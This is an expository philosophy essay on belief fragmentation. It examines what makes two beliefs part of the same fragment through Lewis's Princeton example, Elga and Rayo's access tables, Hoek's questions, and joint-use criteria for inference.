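# What Makes Two Beliefs Part of the Same Fragment

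## What a belief fragment is and why fragments are hard to count

Mental fragmentation is the thesis that a person's beliefs are divided into parts, or fragments, rather than forming one body of information that guides everything the person does. A fragment is a part of a believer's total information that can guide thought or action on some occasions while other parts do not. In *The fragmented mind*, a 2021 collection of papers on the subject, Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri describe an overall belief state made up of several sub-states, which need not agree with one another or together include everything that follows from them. The total belief state is everything the believer has stored or is disposed to act on, across all fragments.

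The rival view is that all of a person's beliefs are active all the time. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the preface paradox*, calls this the Unified Picture and notes that it plays a large role in epistemic logic, Bayesian epistemology and decision theory. Such models represent what someone believes at a given time by a single object, such as a set of possible worlds or an assignment of probabilities. Real people fit these models badly because they fail to use what they know when they need it, and they hold conflicting opinions.

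Fragmentation fits them better, but it raises the question of what makes two beliefs part of the same fragment. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, observes that most writers on fragments offer little more than a few examples and the requirement that each fragment be consistent. The example that much of the literature starts from shows how weak this requirement is.

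### Three beliefs about Princeton

Lewis (1982), in *Logic for Equivocators*, took his example from his own life in Princeton, New Jersey. He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not, because a line within 20 degrees of east–west and a line within 20 degrees of north–south are at least 50 degrees apart.

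In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a person who drew every consequence of these beliefs would believe everything. Lewis did not. His explanation was that his beliefs fell into overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations and never all at once. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. On his account, a person believes something if it is true according to at least one fragment. No fragment contained all three claims, so Lewis believed each one but not their conjunction. Once the fragments came together, he immediately revised his beliefs and concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest.

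Lewis said little about how he behaved while he held these beliefs. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how he might have. When someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. When someone asks him on the train, he points along the tracks. If the railroad comes up while he is on the street, or the street while he is on the train, he says that the two are parallel and indicates where the other one is. He gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to them.

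Egan argues that describing Lewis without fragments, as having a single inconsistent set of beliefs, would predict the wrong behavior, so far as it predicted any. A person who always steered by one impossible map might choose directions at random, give up, or take up non-standard geometry. Lewis instead shows two patterns of behavior, each of which makes sense on a consistent map of Princeton. Egan therefore gives him two maps, one on which the street and the tracks both run north–south and one on which both run east–west. The belief that they are parallel appears on both maps, so Egan calls it "always on".

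Schwarz (2004), in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, sets a fairly demanding test for when a mismatch in behavior calls for positing fragments. The best explanation of some of a person's actions must be that they believe something, the best explanation of other actions must be that they don't, and a change of mind must not account for the difference. Someone who claims to be a vegetarian while eating a steak more likely means something unusual by "vegetarian" than has fragmented beliefs. Lewis's case, with the details Egan adds, passes the test, since it would be strange to say that Lewis changes his mind about the map each time he boards a train.

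### What Lewis and Stalnaker wanted fragments for

Lewis discussed fragmentation in response to a proposal about logic. Some logicians wanted to give up certain classical rules of inference because the premises could be irrelevant to the conclusion. One defense of the proposal was that it would keep a contradiction in a body of information from implying every other claim. Lewis answered that fragmentation already prevents this problem, because people avoid reasoning from mixtures of fragments. Within any single fragment, he was inclined to allow classical logic without restriction.

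Robert Stalnaker came to fragments through a different problem in his book *Inquiry* (1984). He holds that believing something means ruling out the possible worlds in which it is false. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is true in every world where all its premises are true, so anyone who believes the premises has already ruled out every world where the conclusion is false. The account therefore seems to imply that everyone believes all the consequences of their beliefs, including every theorem of mathematics.

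Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, describe Stalnaker's two-step response to the problem of logical omniscience. He first held that people who seem ignorant of a mathematical truth are really ignorant of a fact about language, namely that a certain sentence expresses a truth. This is not enough, because a student may know that each axiom sentence of a system expresses a truth and that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem sentence expresses a truth, but no student knows that about every theorem. So Stalnaker also allowed one person to be in two stable belief states at once, which show up in different situations or different kinds of action. In Bjerring and Tang's illustration, someone has "it is raining" in one fragment and "if it rains, AC Milan's game will be canceled" in another.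 That person knows both things but does not expect the cancellation, because nothing has combined the two.

Stalnaker returned to the subject in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), which describes a shrewd but inarticulate chess player. In Egan's version, the player wins his own game while giving sincere but terrible advice to the people at the next board. One fragment guides his moves and another guides his advice at the same time.

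Lewis needed fragments to separate beliefs that could not all be true. Stalnaker needs them to separate even compatible beliefs, such as the two about rain and football. So consistency may be necessary for two beliefs to share a fragment, but it isn't sufficient. The number of fragments also depends on what they are used to explain. Two are enough for the Princeton example. But Schwarz objects that if every successful calculation joins separate fragments, a person's beliefs must be "almost infinitely fragmented", with virtually every mathematical belief in its own fragment.

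### Eight consistent divisions

Norby and Egan divide the beliefs differently even when retelling the Princeton example. *Against fragmentation* (Norby 2014), which argues that talk of fragments merely redescribes what it should explain, moves the example to an imaginary town. Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that the two are parallel. He sometimes gives directions that would be right if the first two beliefs were true, and sometimes ones that would be right if the third were. Norby's fragmentationist puts the two beliefs about direction in one fragment and the belief about being parallel in another. Egan puts the two beliefs about direction in separate fragments and includes the belief about being parallel in both. Every fragment in both versions is consistent.

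A partition puts each belief in exactly one group, while a cover puts each belief in at least one, so its groups may overlap. The three Princeton beliefs (*tracks*, *street* and *parallel*) have five partitions, but the one that puts all three in a single group is inconsistent, which leaves four. Overlapping fragments can be built from the three pairs of beliefs, each of which is consistent. Any two pairs include all three beliefs, which gives three covers, and using all three pairs gives a fourth.

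| Fragments | What the believer can conclude inside some fragment |
|---|---|
| *tracks* / *street* / *parallel* | nothing further |
| *tracks* + *street* / *parallel* | street and tracks lie at right angles |
| *tracks* + *parallel* / *street* | Nassau Street runs north–south |
| *street* + *parallel* / *tracks* | the tracks run east–west |
| *tracks* + *parallel* / *street* + *parallel* | Nassau Street runs north–south; the tracks run east–west |
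| *tracks* + *street* / *tracks* + *parallel* | street and tracks lie at right angles; Nassau Street runs north–south |
| *tracks* + *street* / *street* + *parallel* | street and tracks lie at right angles; the tracks run east–west |
| all three pairs | all three of these conclusions |

The right-hand column omits "roughly", as Egan does, and follows Lewis in letting each fragment contain whatever its members imply. Every row of that column is different. On the division that Lewis and Egan favor, Lewis believes in one fragment that Nassau Street runs east–west and in another that it runs north–south. Norby's Magellan believes that the two streets lie at right angles, and also that they are parallel, but he has no conflicting beliefs about which way Banana Street runs. Choosing a division therefore means choosing an account of what the person believes.

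Requiring the fewest fragments does not pick out one row, because six of the eight divisions have two. Requiring the largest consistent fragments selects only the last row, but that is the wrong answer for Lewis, because it puts *tracks* and *street* together in one fragment and he says that they belonged to different ones. The problem grows quickly with more beliefs. Ten beliefs have 115,975 partitions. If the only clash among them is between three that cannot all be true, consistency rules out 4,140 of those partitions and leaves 111,835.

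Behavior narrows down the possible divisions further. Magellan gives directions that fit *tracks* and *street* together, and Lewis never does, so it may be right to divide the two men's beliefs differently. But the dispositions Egan lists do not settle even Lewis's case, because each draws on only one of the three beliefs. Pointing north from Nassau Street takes *street*, pointing north from the train takes *tracks*, and walking at right angles from one to the other takes *parallel*. Three fragments with one belief each would produce all of this behavior.

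It would be more informative to ask Lewis, while he is on the train, which compass direction Nassau Street runs in. He has combined *tracks* and *parallel* if he says "north–south", but not if he says "east–west" or has no idea. Egan places the two beliefs in one fragment whatever the answer, because both are available to Lewis on the train. Someone who disagrees with Egan about what sharing a fragment is, and thinks that beliefs share one only if they combine in reasoning, would want to hear the answer first.

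### The same-fragment relation

Two pieces of information stand in the same-fragment relation when they belong to one fragment. Each criterion is a proposal about what this relation consists in, and the relation's formal properties determine what kind of division into fragments results.

Three properties of relations matter here. A relation is reflexive if everything bears it to itself. It is symmetric if, whenever A bears it to B, B bears it to A. It is transitive if, whenever A bears it to B and B bears it to C, A bears it to C. "Is the same height as" has all three. "Lives within a mile of" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, since each person along a road can live within a mile of the next while the first and last live many miles apart.

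Only a relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive sorts things into a partition. Each belief has a collection of beliefs that share a fragment with it. If A's and C's collections have a member B in common, then A is related to B and, by symmetry, B is related to C, so by transitivity A is related to C. The same reasoning applies to every other member, so the two collections are identical. No belief is therefore in two different collections, and reflexivity puts each belief in at least one. Conversely, for any partition, the relation "is in the same group as" has all three properties.

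Every belief trivially shares a fragment with itself, so reflexivity holds. Symmetry is nearly as easy to secure, but a careless criterion can lose it. If sharing a fragment meant that the first belief brings the second to mind, a street name might remind someone of a song that doesn't remind them of the street. Transitivity is the main difficulty. It fails in Lewis's own description of his case, where *tracks* shares a fragment with *parallel*, and *parallel* shares one with *street*, but *tracks* and *street* share none.

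Lewis would not have minded, as he wanted the fragments to overlap. There is also a good general reason to expect overlap, which Johnston gives: whatever else people are thinking about, they need basic beliefs about such things as the structure of space and simple physical laws more or less all of the time. A strict partition would lock each of these into one fragment and withhold it from the rest. (A partition could return if one sorted stored copies of information instead of the information itself, with a separate copy of *parallel* for the street and for the train. Whether people have such copies is a question about memory.)

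When fragments overlap, knowing which pairs of beliefs share a fragment may not be enough to identify the fragments. In the last row of the table, every pair shares a fragment, but no fragment contains all three beliefs. Sharing a fragment is still a reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation here, so it groups all three jointly inconsistent beliefs together. Someone with all three beliefs in one inconsistent fragment would have exactly the same list of pairs. A criterion that permits overlap must therefore determine which larger groups count as fragments, as well as which pairs go together.

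### What a criterion has to deliver

A criterion is determinate if, given all the facts, it settles which items share a fragment, except in a few borderline cases. A division is non-arbitrary if something about the believer justifies each choice it depends on, such as where to set a threshold.

Determinacy leaves room for some vagueness, as the Princeton case shows. Lewis could have meant "to within 15 degrees" by "roughly", or 25, but the three beliefs clash at any tolerance below 30 degrees, so the exact figure doesn't matter. It does matter for a rule that puts two beliefs in the same fragment if they are active together on at least 70 percent of the occasions when either is active. For some believer, a threshold of 60 percent might yield two fragments, 70 four and 80 nine. The rule is precise, because it sorts every pair once the threshold is fixed. But if nothing about the believer favors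 70 over 60, the number of fragments is determined by whoever picked the threshold.

So a criterion can pass one test and fail the other. The 70 percent rule is determinate, but its division is arbitrary. Consistency involves no threshold, but it allows eight divisions of three beliefs. Failing either test would be damaging if fragments are meant to explain what people do. In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Murez thinks that fragments face a similar dilemma and threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

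Egan mentions questions, tasks, circumstances, physical locations and incoming stimuli among the things that might distinguish one fragment from another, and borrows Dirk Kindermann's phrase "the vexed question of how to individuate fragments". Five broader criteria cover most of what philosophers have proposed or could propose. The first, which is closest to Egan's treatment of Princeton, is that two beliefs share a fragment when the same situations or tasks make both available. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, develop this idea into tables that pair each such condition with the information available under it. The second is joint use, which Lewis's remark about not reasoning from mixtures suggests. On this criterion, beliefs share a fragment when a person can use them as premises in one episode of reasoning. The third is format, the kind of representation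 that carries the information, which might put the chess player's skill at the board in one fragment and his spoken advice in another. The fourth is co-activation, on which beliefs share a fragment when they tend to be active on the same occasions. The fifth is that two beliefs share a fragment when the mind stores and revises them as a unit.

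## Shared access conditions

On the first criterion, two pieces of information share a fragment when the same conditions make both of them available, meaning accessible without a long search or calculation. Elga and Rayo illustrate the difference between having information and having it available with the computer hackers of the early 1980s, who prized reverse phone books, which listed entries by number instead of by name. A reverse phone book contained the same listings as the ordinary one for the same area, but a hacker who knew only a number could use it to find the name at once. With the ordinary book, the hacker might have had to search hundreds of pages.

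A person can also recall a fact quickly for one purpose but not for another. Elga and Rayo record such differences in an access table, which lists the information available under each access condition. An access condition (they call it an "elicitation condition") is a situation in which the person has to do or decide something, such as how to answer a particular question.

### Jack and his neighbor

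In Elga and Rayo's main example, Jack has a neighbor he rarely sees, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she's the person in 23-H. But if someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he insists that he knows it but can't recall it.

Jack's access table lists the situations he might face and, next to each, the information he could use in it straight away. In this case there are two situations, since someone may give him a name and ask for the apartment, or give him an apartment and ask for the name.

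| Access condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

A complete table would have many more rows, and far more information in each. Together with Jack's desires, it lets us predict what he will do. If he wants to deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, he will take it to 23-H. If he is standing outside 23-H and wants to greet the occupant by name, he won't be able to.

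In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) turn this into a rule for rational choice. They give each condition *c* its own probability function, P_c, which represents how confident the person is of various things under that condition. Someone in condition *c* should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to P_c. In the simplest version, an option's expected utility is the value of its outcome in each possible world, multiplied by the probability P_c gives that world and summed over all the worlds. The other rows of the table don't affect the choice.

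An access table shows what information Jack can use, but not how he stores it. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, who points out that people who order a book may care only that it ships quickly, not whether the seller had a copy in the warehouse or printed one on demand. On this criterion, two pieces of information can belong to the same fragment even if Jack stores them separately or works one of them out on the spot.

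Access conditions are needed to explain why Jack can answer one question but not the other. If he simply believed that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, he should be able to answer both, and if he simply lacked that belief, he should be able to answer neither. One could say instead that he lacks the belief until someone mentions her name, and then quickly acquires it. Elga and Rayo reply that something about Jack beforehand must explain why the answer comes to him so easily. The obvious candidate is a memory, but a description of that memory has to include which questions bring the name or the apartment back to him, and these are access conditions too.

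### Two witnesses with the same fragments

Access conditions may explain why people have fragments, but they are also needed to describe the fragments, as Elga and Rayo's example of two witnesses shows. The first witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police lineups, but with a sketch artist she just as confidently produces a fat face with no beard. The second witness also picks thin faces from lineups and produces a fat one with the artist, but the lineup faces have no beard and the sketched face has one.

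| Access condition | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the perpetrator out of a lineup | The perpetrator had a beard | The perpetrator had no beard |
| Helping to produce a sketch | The perpetrator had no beard | The perpetrator had a beard |

The two witnesses differ only in which fragment guides which activity. The first witness isn't merely unsure about the beard, since she is confident both times and doesn't hesitate. Saying that she believes both that the perpetrator had a beard and that he had none doesn't distinguish her from the second witness, because the same would also be true of the second witness, who would pick a different man out of the same lineup. Listing their fragments doesn't distinguish them either, because each witness has one fragment with the beard and one without.

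Egan makes the same point about Lewis and his two maps of Princeton. Someone else could have the same two maps but use each one where Lewis uses the other, and would then give different directions. Egan compares a fragmented mind to an atlas. A complete description must include both the pages and when the person turns to each one. A fragment therefore needs both a body of information and the conditions under which that information guides the person.

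### From rows to fragments

An access table doesn't by itself determine what counts as a fragment. One rule would count each row as a separate fragment. Another would count each distinct body of information as a fragment and attach to it all the conditions under which it is available.

Counting one fragment per row and counting one per distinct body of information both give Jack two fragments, and each witness two. The two rules give different counts for someone whose beliefs are not divided at all. Elga and Rayo describe a perfectly coherent person as one whose access table has only one row. But this person faces as many different questions as anyone else, and one could write a row for each. The table has a single row only if one merges the rows that have the same contents. The rule of one fragment per row would give a person who could use everything she knew at every moment as many fragments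 as there were situations for her to face. Fragmentation would then no longer distinguish anyone from anyone else. So the criterion works better with one fragment per distinct body of information.

Oddly, this allows one fragment to lie wholly inside another. If everything else Jack knows is available to him under both conditions, his second row contains the same information as his first, minus the fact about 23-H. Refusing to count the smaller fragment would leave Jack with only one, but he is supposed to be a standard example of someone with several.

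A list of which pairs of beliefs share a fragment is also uninformative in Jack's case. If two pieces of information share a fragment whenever some row contains both, the fact about 23-H shares a fragment with everything else Jack knows, because the first row contains everything he knows. The list would be the same for someone with perfect recall.

A stricter reading of "available under the same conditions" would require two pieces of information to appear in exactly the same rows. This is an equivalence relation, so it partitions Jack's information, with the fact about 23-H in one group and everything else in the other. But Lewis's belief that the street and the railroad are parallel is available to him both on Nassau Street and on the train, while his original beliefs about the street and the tracks are each available in only one of those places. The strict reading would put each of these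 three beliefs in a different group, so neither of the maps that Egan uses to explain Lewis's behavior would be a fragment. It's better to take the fragments to be the bodies of information in the rows, and to accept that a list of pairs doesn't identify them.

### How finely to divide the conditions

Jack's table sorts situations by what someone asks him, but it could also sort them by who asks and where. If either his sister or the mail carrier may ask, in either the kitchen or the hallway, the two questions become eight access conditions. Assuming that neither the person nor the room affects what Jack remembers, four of the eight rows contain the fact about 23-H and the other four contain nothing relevant. Counting each row as a fragment would take Jack from two fragments to eight, although nothing about him has changed. Counting distinct bodies of information still gives two, and would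 do so even if ten more distinctions of this kind, such as morning or afternoon, increased the number of rows to 8,192.

The second way of counting deals with distinctions that make no difference to what information is available, but there may be few of those. The eight rows contain only two bodies of information because the table lists only the fact about 23-H. In a complete table, the row for Jack's sister in the kitchen would include the information that she is there and that they are in the kitchen. One could list only what Jack knew before he was in the situation. But seeing his sister may bring back some old memories more readily than seeing the mail carrier does, and then the rows would differ again.

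Degrees of confidence add to the difficulty. If each row contains a probability function, two rows have the same contents only when their probabilities match exactly. If Jack is 90 percent sure of a claim under one condition, 92 percent sure under another and 94 percent sure under a third, requiring an exact match gives him three fragments. Ignoring differences of up to two percentage points doesn't sort the rows into groups, because matching is then no longer transitive (90 matches 92 and 92 matches 94, but 90 doesn't match 94).

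Elga and Rayo call the question of how finely to divide the conditions "pressing", since a table with overly specific conditions would merely list what the person does in each of them. They answer that the right set of conditions strikes "a good balance" between two requirements. The conditions should be fine enough to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough for the table to remain a reasonably systematic description. Elga and Rayo don't appeal to how the mind works, because they want to be able to say that two creatures have the same information under the same condition even if their minds are built quite differently. Their example is the drinkers of many alien species in the *Star Wars* cantina.

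The requirements rule out some tables. The table with eight rows is less systematic than the one with two and accounts for no more dispositions. A table with one row can't account for Jack's success with one question and his failure with the other. But to choose between less extreme tables, we need to know how many more dispositions an extra row must account for to be worth adding.

An extended version of Jack's case makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose Jack has a second neighbor, Carl, in apartment 12-B. Twenty times, ten for each neighbor, someone gives Jack the name and asks for the apartment, and he always answers correctly. Another twenty times, again ten for each neighbor, someone gives him the apartment and asks for the name, and he usually fails. But he remembers Beatrice's name all three times someone asks about 23-H in the lobby, and Carl's the one time someone asks about 12-B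 in the garden. He never remembers Carl's name in the lobby or Beatrice's in the garden.

| Conditions | Rows | Occasions accounted for | Distinct bodies of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| Divided by question | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| Lobby separated as well | 3 | 39 | 3 |
| Garden separated as well | 4 | 40 | 4 |

The table with one row treats both facts as always available, so it fits the twenty questions Jack finds easy and his four successes with the others. If each extra row must account for at least five more occasions, his table should have two rows. If two more occasions are enough, it should have three, and if one is enough, it should have four. Each threshold gives him a different number of fragments, even if we count only distinct bodies of information.

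Elga and Rayo's requirements don't specify how much an extra row counts against a table. A defender might dismiss Jack's success in the garden as a fluke, since one success hardly amounts to a disposition, but then we would need to know how many successes do. The balance depends on a number, as does the rule that two beliefs share a fragment if they are active together 70 percent of the time, and nothing about Jack seems to favor one number over another.

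They may not regard this as a defect. In the 2021 paper, they allow that different theoretical purposes might call for different tables. They leave open whether one could combine these into a single "super table", and also whether anyone has one correct table. But Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, thinks the theory needs more constraints. Some way of pairing information with situations will always fit whatever a person does, and usually many will.

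### What the conditions should specify

One way to constrain the table is to restrict what can count as a condition. Places are enough for Lewis's case, since he uses one map on Nassau Street and the other on the train. Jack could hear both questions in the same room, so places wouldn't work for him, but incoming stimuli would, because the two questions sound different.

Egan adapts from Stalnaker the example of a chess player who plays well and gives bad advice at the same time. If the conditions specified only times, a single row of the table would have to contain both the sound beliefs that guide his moves and the unsound ones that guide his advice. Adding places or stimuli wouldn't separate these beliefs, because he does both activities in the same room, seeing the same boards and hearing the same voices. The conditions therefore have to specify tasks as well as times, with one row for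 choosing his own moves and another for advising other people.

Elga and Rayo describe a different kind of case that also supports this. A patient with visual agnosia, a disorder that makes it hard to recognize things by sight, looks at a surface with a diagonal slot. She can't say how the slot is oriented or hold a card at the same angle. But when someone asks her to put the card into the slot, she turns it correctly as her hand approaches. The slot's angle is available to her when she inserts the card, but not when she tries to describe or match the angle.

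Questions are the main alternative to tasks. On Seth Yalcin's view, people believe things relative to questions, and a question is a partition of the possible worlds with one cell for each complete answer. *Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) extends this approach from what people say to what they do. In one of Hoek's examples, Juliet finds a message with a smudged phone number ending in 6300. She instantly recognizes it as Romeo's and goes to see him. He isn't in, so she tries to call him from a phone booth, but she can't remember the last four digits of his number. At home her question was whose number ends in 6300, and in the phone booth it was how Romeo's number ends. The same fact answers both questions, but they divide the possible worlds differently. Jack's two questions are related in much the same way.

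Hoek also gives an account of which question a choice raises, which bears on how finely to divide the conditions. In an example Hoek takes from Richard Jeffrey, a guest must decide which wine to bring to a dinner without knowing what the food will be. Each combination of wine and dish is given a number for how well the two go together.

| Wine | Chicken | Beef | Herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | −1 | 1 |
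| Red | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rosé | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

A choice raises a question only if each option has the same value throughout each cell of the question's partition. For a choice of wine, "What's for dinner?" meets this condition. "Is it beef?" does not, because chicken and herring would be in the same cell and red wine goes better with chicken than with herring. "What's for dinner, and is the host wearing a tie?" also meets the condition, but it is finer than necessary. There is always a coarsest question that meets it, which puts two worlds in the same cell whenever every option has the same value in both. In this example, that question is "What's for dinner?"

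In Jack's case, this would reduce the eight rows to two without any balancing. If he cares only about giving the right answer, the value of his options doesn't depend on whether his sister or the mail carrier is asking, or in which room. The division also depends on what Jack wants rather than on a choice by the theorist, which is an advantage over a balance whose weights aren't fixed. But the questions may be very fine-grained. If a guest thinks white wine goes even slightly better with roast chicken than with fried chicken, the guest's question has more cells. Ignoring small differences would require a threshold again.

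Hoek objects to Elga and Rayo's approach because their conditions are independent of what a belief is about. Suppose Mary eats beans every day because she thinks that doing so will keep her healthy. Her belief seems to explain her habit well. But if it guides her only when some separately specified condition holds, it's unclear why we should expect her to eat beans every day rather than only when that condition holds. On Hoek's view, the question that a belief answers is part of its content, so the content itself indicates when the belief will guide her. Elga and Rayo can reply that a table in which Mary's belief came and went for no reason would be unsystematic. That makes such tables unattractive, but it doesn't explain why her belief should be available when it is.

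Even so, questions alone don't separate all the cases. Elga and Rayo move Lewis's example to London, where a man called Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east–west whenever he walks to Leicester Square and as running north–south whenever he takes the train. There seems to be just one question, which way the road runs, and he acts on two answers to it. The patient with agnosia likewise has the answer to a single question for one action only. One could try to find two questions in each case by including how Andy is traveling or what the patient is doing with her hand. But then the questions would do their work only by including the task. (Hoek isn't trying to individuate fragments, and regards a person's beliefs as a single, loosely connected "web of questions".)

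Defining access conditions by task works better, but it doesn't cover everything that Elga and Rayo want to describe. In their 2021 paper, they consider someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" but can't think of an English word that ends in "mt". The access table has one row for working on the puzzle when the word "dreamt" is salient and another for when it isn't. The task and the question are the same in both rows, which differ only in whether the solver has the word in mind. If such differences count, the conditions can become very fine. They also come close to restating what they should help to explain, because it explains little to say that the solution is available to people who have just thought of the right word.

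In *Fragmented Justification*, a dissertation on when it is rational to be fragmented, Pillin (2026) also doubts that tasks are enough to tell fragments apart, because tasks can overlap or be closely related. Pillin instead distinguishes fragments by the person's circumstances, which include perspective, focus, practical goals, background assumptions and accessible information.

This allows a person to use several fragments for one task. Pillin's example is a climate scientist who uses two equally reliable models that start from the same record of past emissions. One assumes high future emissions and predicts that global warming will exceed 2 degrees Celsius this century. The other assumes low emissions and predicts that it will not. The scientist has a fragment for each set of assumptions, but someone deciding on climate policy may need to consider both. An access table with one row for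 each task would list only one body of information for that decision.

Pillin's list of circumstances is more flexible than a list of tasks, but it makes it harder to decide how finely to divide them. Perspective and focus can change gradually, and a small shift in either presumably doesn't create a new fragment. Pillin holds that no precise rule can set the maximum number of fragments a person can rationally have. Using accessible information to divide circumstances would be circular, because the present criterion is supposed to explain what makes pieces of information accessible together. Pillin also allows fragments to differ in their standards for weighing evidence, so two distinct fragments could contain the same information. Counting bodies of information would then give too few fragments.

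## Joint use in inference

On the joint-use criterion, two beliefs belong to the same fragment when the believer can use them together as premises in one episode of reasoning. A person can have both beliefs available at the same moment and still not combine them. For example, someone may know that it's raining and that rain stops tonight's game, and be ready to report either fact, yet set out for the stadium.

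Joint use in inference is a stricter requirement than shared availability. Johnston notes that beliefs someone uses in a single episode of reasoning are, by definition, accessible together, but the football fan example shows that beliefs accessible together need not be used together. This can't happen within a row of Elga and Rayo's access tables. Each row contains a probability function, so anyone who is certain of both facts under one condition is also certain, under that condition, that there will be no game.

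### At once, with effort, or in fact

The criterion has three versions. Two beliefs might share a fragment if the believer can combine them at once, if the believer can combine them with effort, or only if the believer has actually combined them.

If two beliefs belong to the same fragment whenever the believer could combine them with effort, fragments become too large. Lewis eventually combined his three beliefs about Princeton, so he could have done so all along, and they would have formed a single inconsistent fragment from the start. With enough time, most people could combine almost any two things they know. One could limit the effort, but a limit of a minute and a limit of an hour would give different fragments, and nothing about the believer seems to make either limit the right one.

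Requiring that a person has actually combined two beliefs in inference makes fragments too small. Someone with 10,000 beliefs has almost 50 million pairs, and combining every pair would take nearly 24 years at one pair every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day. The beliefs that spiders have eight legs and that Paris is in France would be in separate fragments until the person happened to reason from both together, although nothing prevents the person from doing so.

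The remaining option is to count two beliefs as part of the same fragment if a person can combine them at once. This is closest to what Lewis and Stalnaker wanted, because it concerns what a person can draw on when acting. The test still needs a time limit, perhaps a few seconds. It must also specify what the person is already thinking about, since what they can combine at once depends on that.

### Why joint use gives overlapping fragments

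The ability to combine two beliefs immediately is not transitive. Suppose Ruth knows that the ferry doesn't run on Founders' Day (*ferry*), that Founders' Day is May 14 (*holiday*), and that she has a job interview on May 14 (*interview*). If someone asks which day in May the ferry doesn't run, she combines *ferry* and *holiday* and says the 14th. If someone asks whether she is free on Founders' Day, she combines *holiday* and *interview* and says no. But thinking about the ferry doesn't remind her of the interview, or the other way around, so it doesn't occur to her that she'll have to drive to the interview.

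One could restore transitivity by saying that beliefs share a fragment whenever a chain of combinable beliefs connects them. Ruth's three beliefs would then share a fragment, but so would almost all of almost everyone's beliefs, because beliefs about dates, places and everyday physics combine with so many others. Alternatively, one could require two beliefs to combine with exactly the same others. *Ferry* and *interview* each combine only with *holiday*, so this rule would put those two in one fragment and *holiday* in another, even though Ruth easily combines *holiday* with each of them and fails to combine them with each other.

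It seems better to accept the overlap and identify fragments with the largest usable sets, which are sets of beliefs that the person can use together but could not if any other belief were added. Ruth has two such sets, *ferry* with *holiday* and *holiday* with *interview*.

### Three facts but not eight

Appealing to the largest sets of beliefs that someone can use together is less helpful when they fail to draw an inference because it has too many premises. Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, points out that people can typically combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. The fragmentation models that Schwarz knows of don't account for this.

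One of Schwarz's examples is the rule that a whole number is divisible by 3 if and only if the sum of its digits is. Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why this holds for two-digit numbers. Take 57, which is 5 tens and 7. Each ten is a nine and a one, so 57 is 5 nines plus 5 plus 7. The nines are divisible by 3, so 57 is divisible by 3 if and only if 5 plus 7 is. She already knew each fact in the explanation but had not put them together, and Schwarz calls this a problem of access rather than ignorance.

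Suppose someone has eight beliefs and can combine any three of them but never four. Each of the 56 possible groups of three is then a largest usable set. Each belief belongs to 21 of these groups, because there are 21 ways to choose the other two beliefs from the remaining seven.

Testing pairs of beliefs wouldn't reveal the limit. This person can combine the beliefs in all 28 pairs, but so can someone who can use all eight beliefs at once. Testing all 56 groups of three wouldn't reveal a difference either. The difference would first appear with groups of four, and this person would fail with all 70.

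| Most beliefs the person can combine | Largest usable sets | Sets containing any given belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 28 | 7 |
| 3 | 56 | 21 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 |
| 5 | 56 | 35 |
| 6 | 28 | 21 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

The number of sets doesn't measure how divided the person is. Someone who can combine any seven of the eight beliefs, but not all eight, has eight sets, and so does someone who can't combine any two. With 1,000 beliefs and a limit of three at a time, there would be 166,167,000 sets.

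It's hard to see what is gained by calling these sets fragments. All 56 follow from there being eight beliefs and a limit of three. None of the sets has a subject of its own or guides the person in one kind of situation rather than another. Lewis's fragments are different, because it matters which beliefs are in them. He kept his original beliefs about the street and the tracks apart, although he could combine two beliefs about directions. The word "fragment" is useful for failures like his, in which someone does not combine certain beliefs but does combine others that are equally numerous and difficult. Where only the number of premises matters, "a limit on reasoning" would be clearer.

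The number of fragments also depends on how much effort one allows. Someone who can combine three premises at a time can get through eight in four steps by carrying forward intermediate conclusions. So the same eight beliefs form 56 fragments if the person is allowed only one step, and may form a single fragment if there is time for all four. In practice, people may not know which facts to start with. Schwarz adds that they may also fail to find the information they need, or may have it in a form that is hard to convert into the one the task requires.

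### Do failed deductions break fragments up?

If people can fail to draw a conclusion only because its premises lie in different fragments, every such failure requires another division between fragments. Schwarz's blog post *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* describes a bad chess player who knows the rules and the position of the pieces. Together these entail that one move is better than another, but the player chooses the worse one. On the fragmentation account, the player must have been ignorant of or mistaken about the rules or the position when choosing, even though the player took both into account.

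A reader of the post replied that players who know the rules and the position equally well can still differ in how far ahead they look, perhaps thirty moves or three. That is a sensible explanation of bad chess without fragments. But as Schwarz answered, someone who explains every missed consequence by fragmentation has to say that the player failed to combine their knowledge of the rules with their knowledge of the position.

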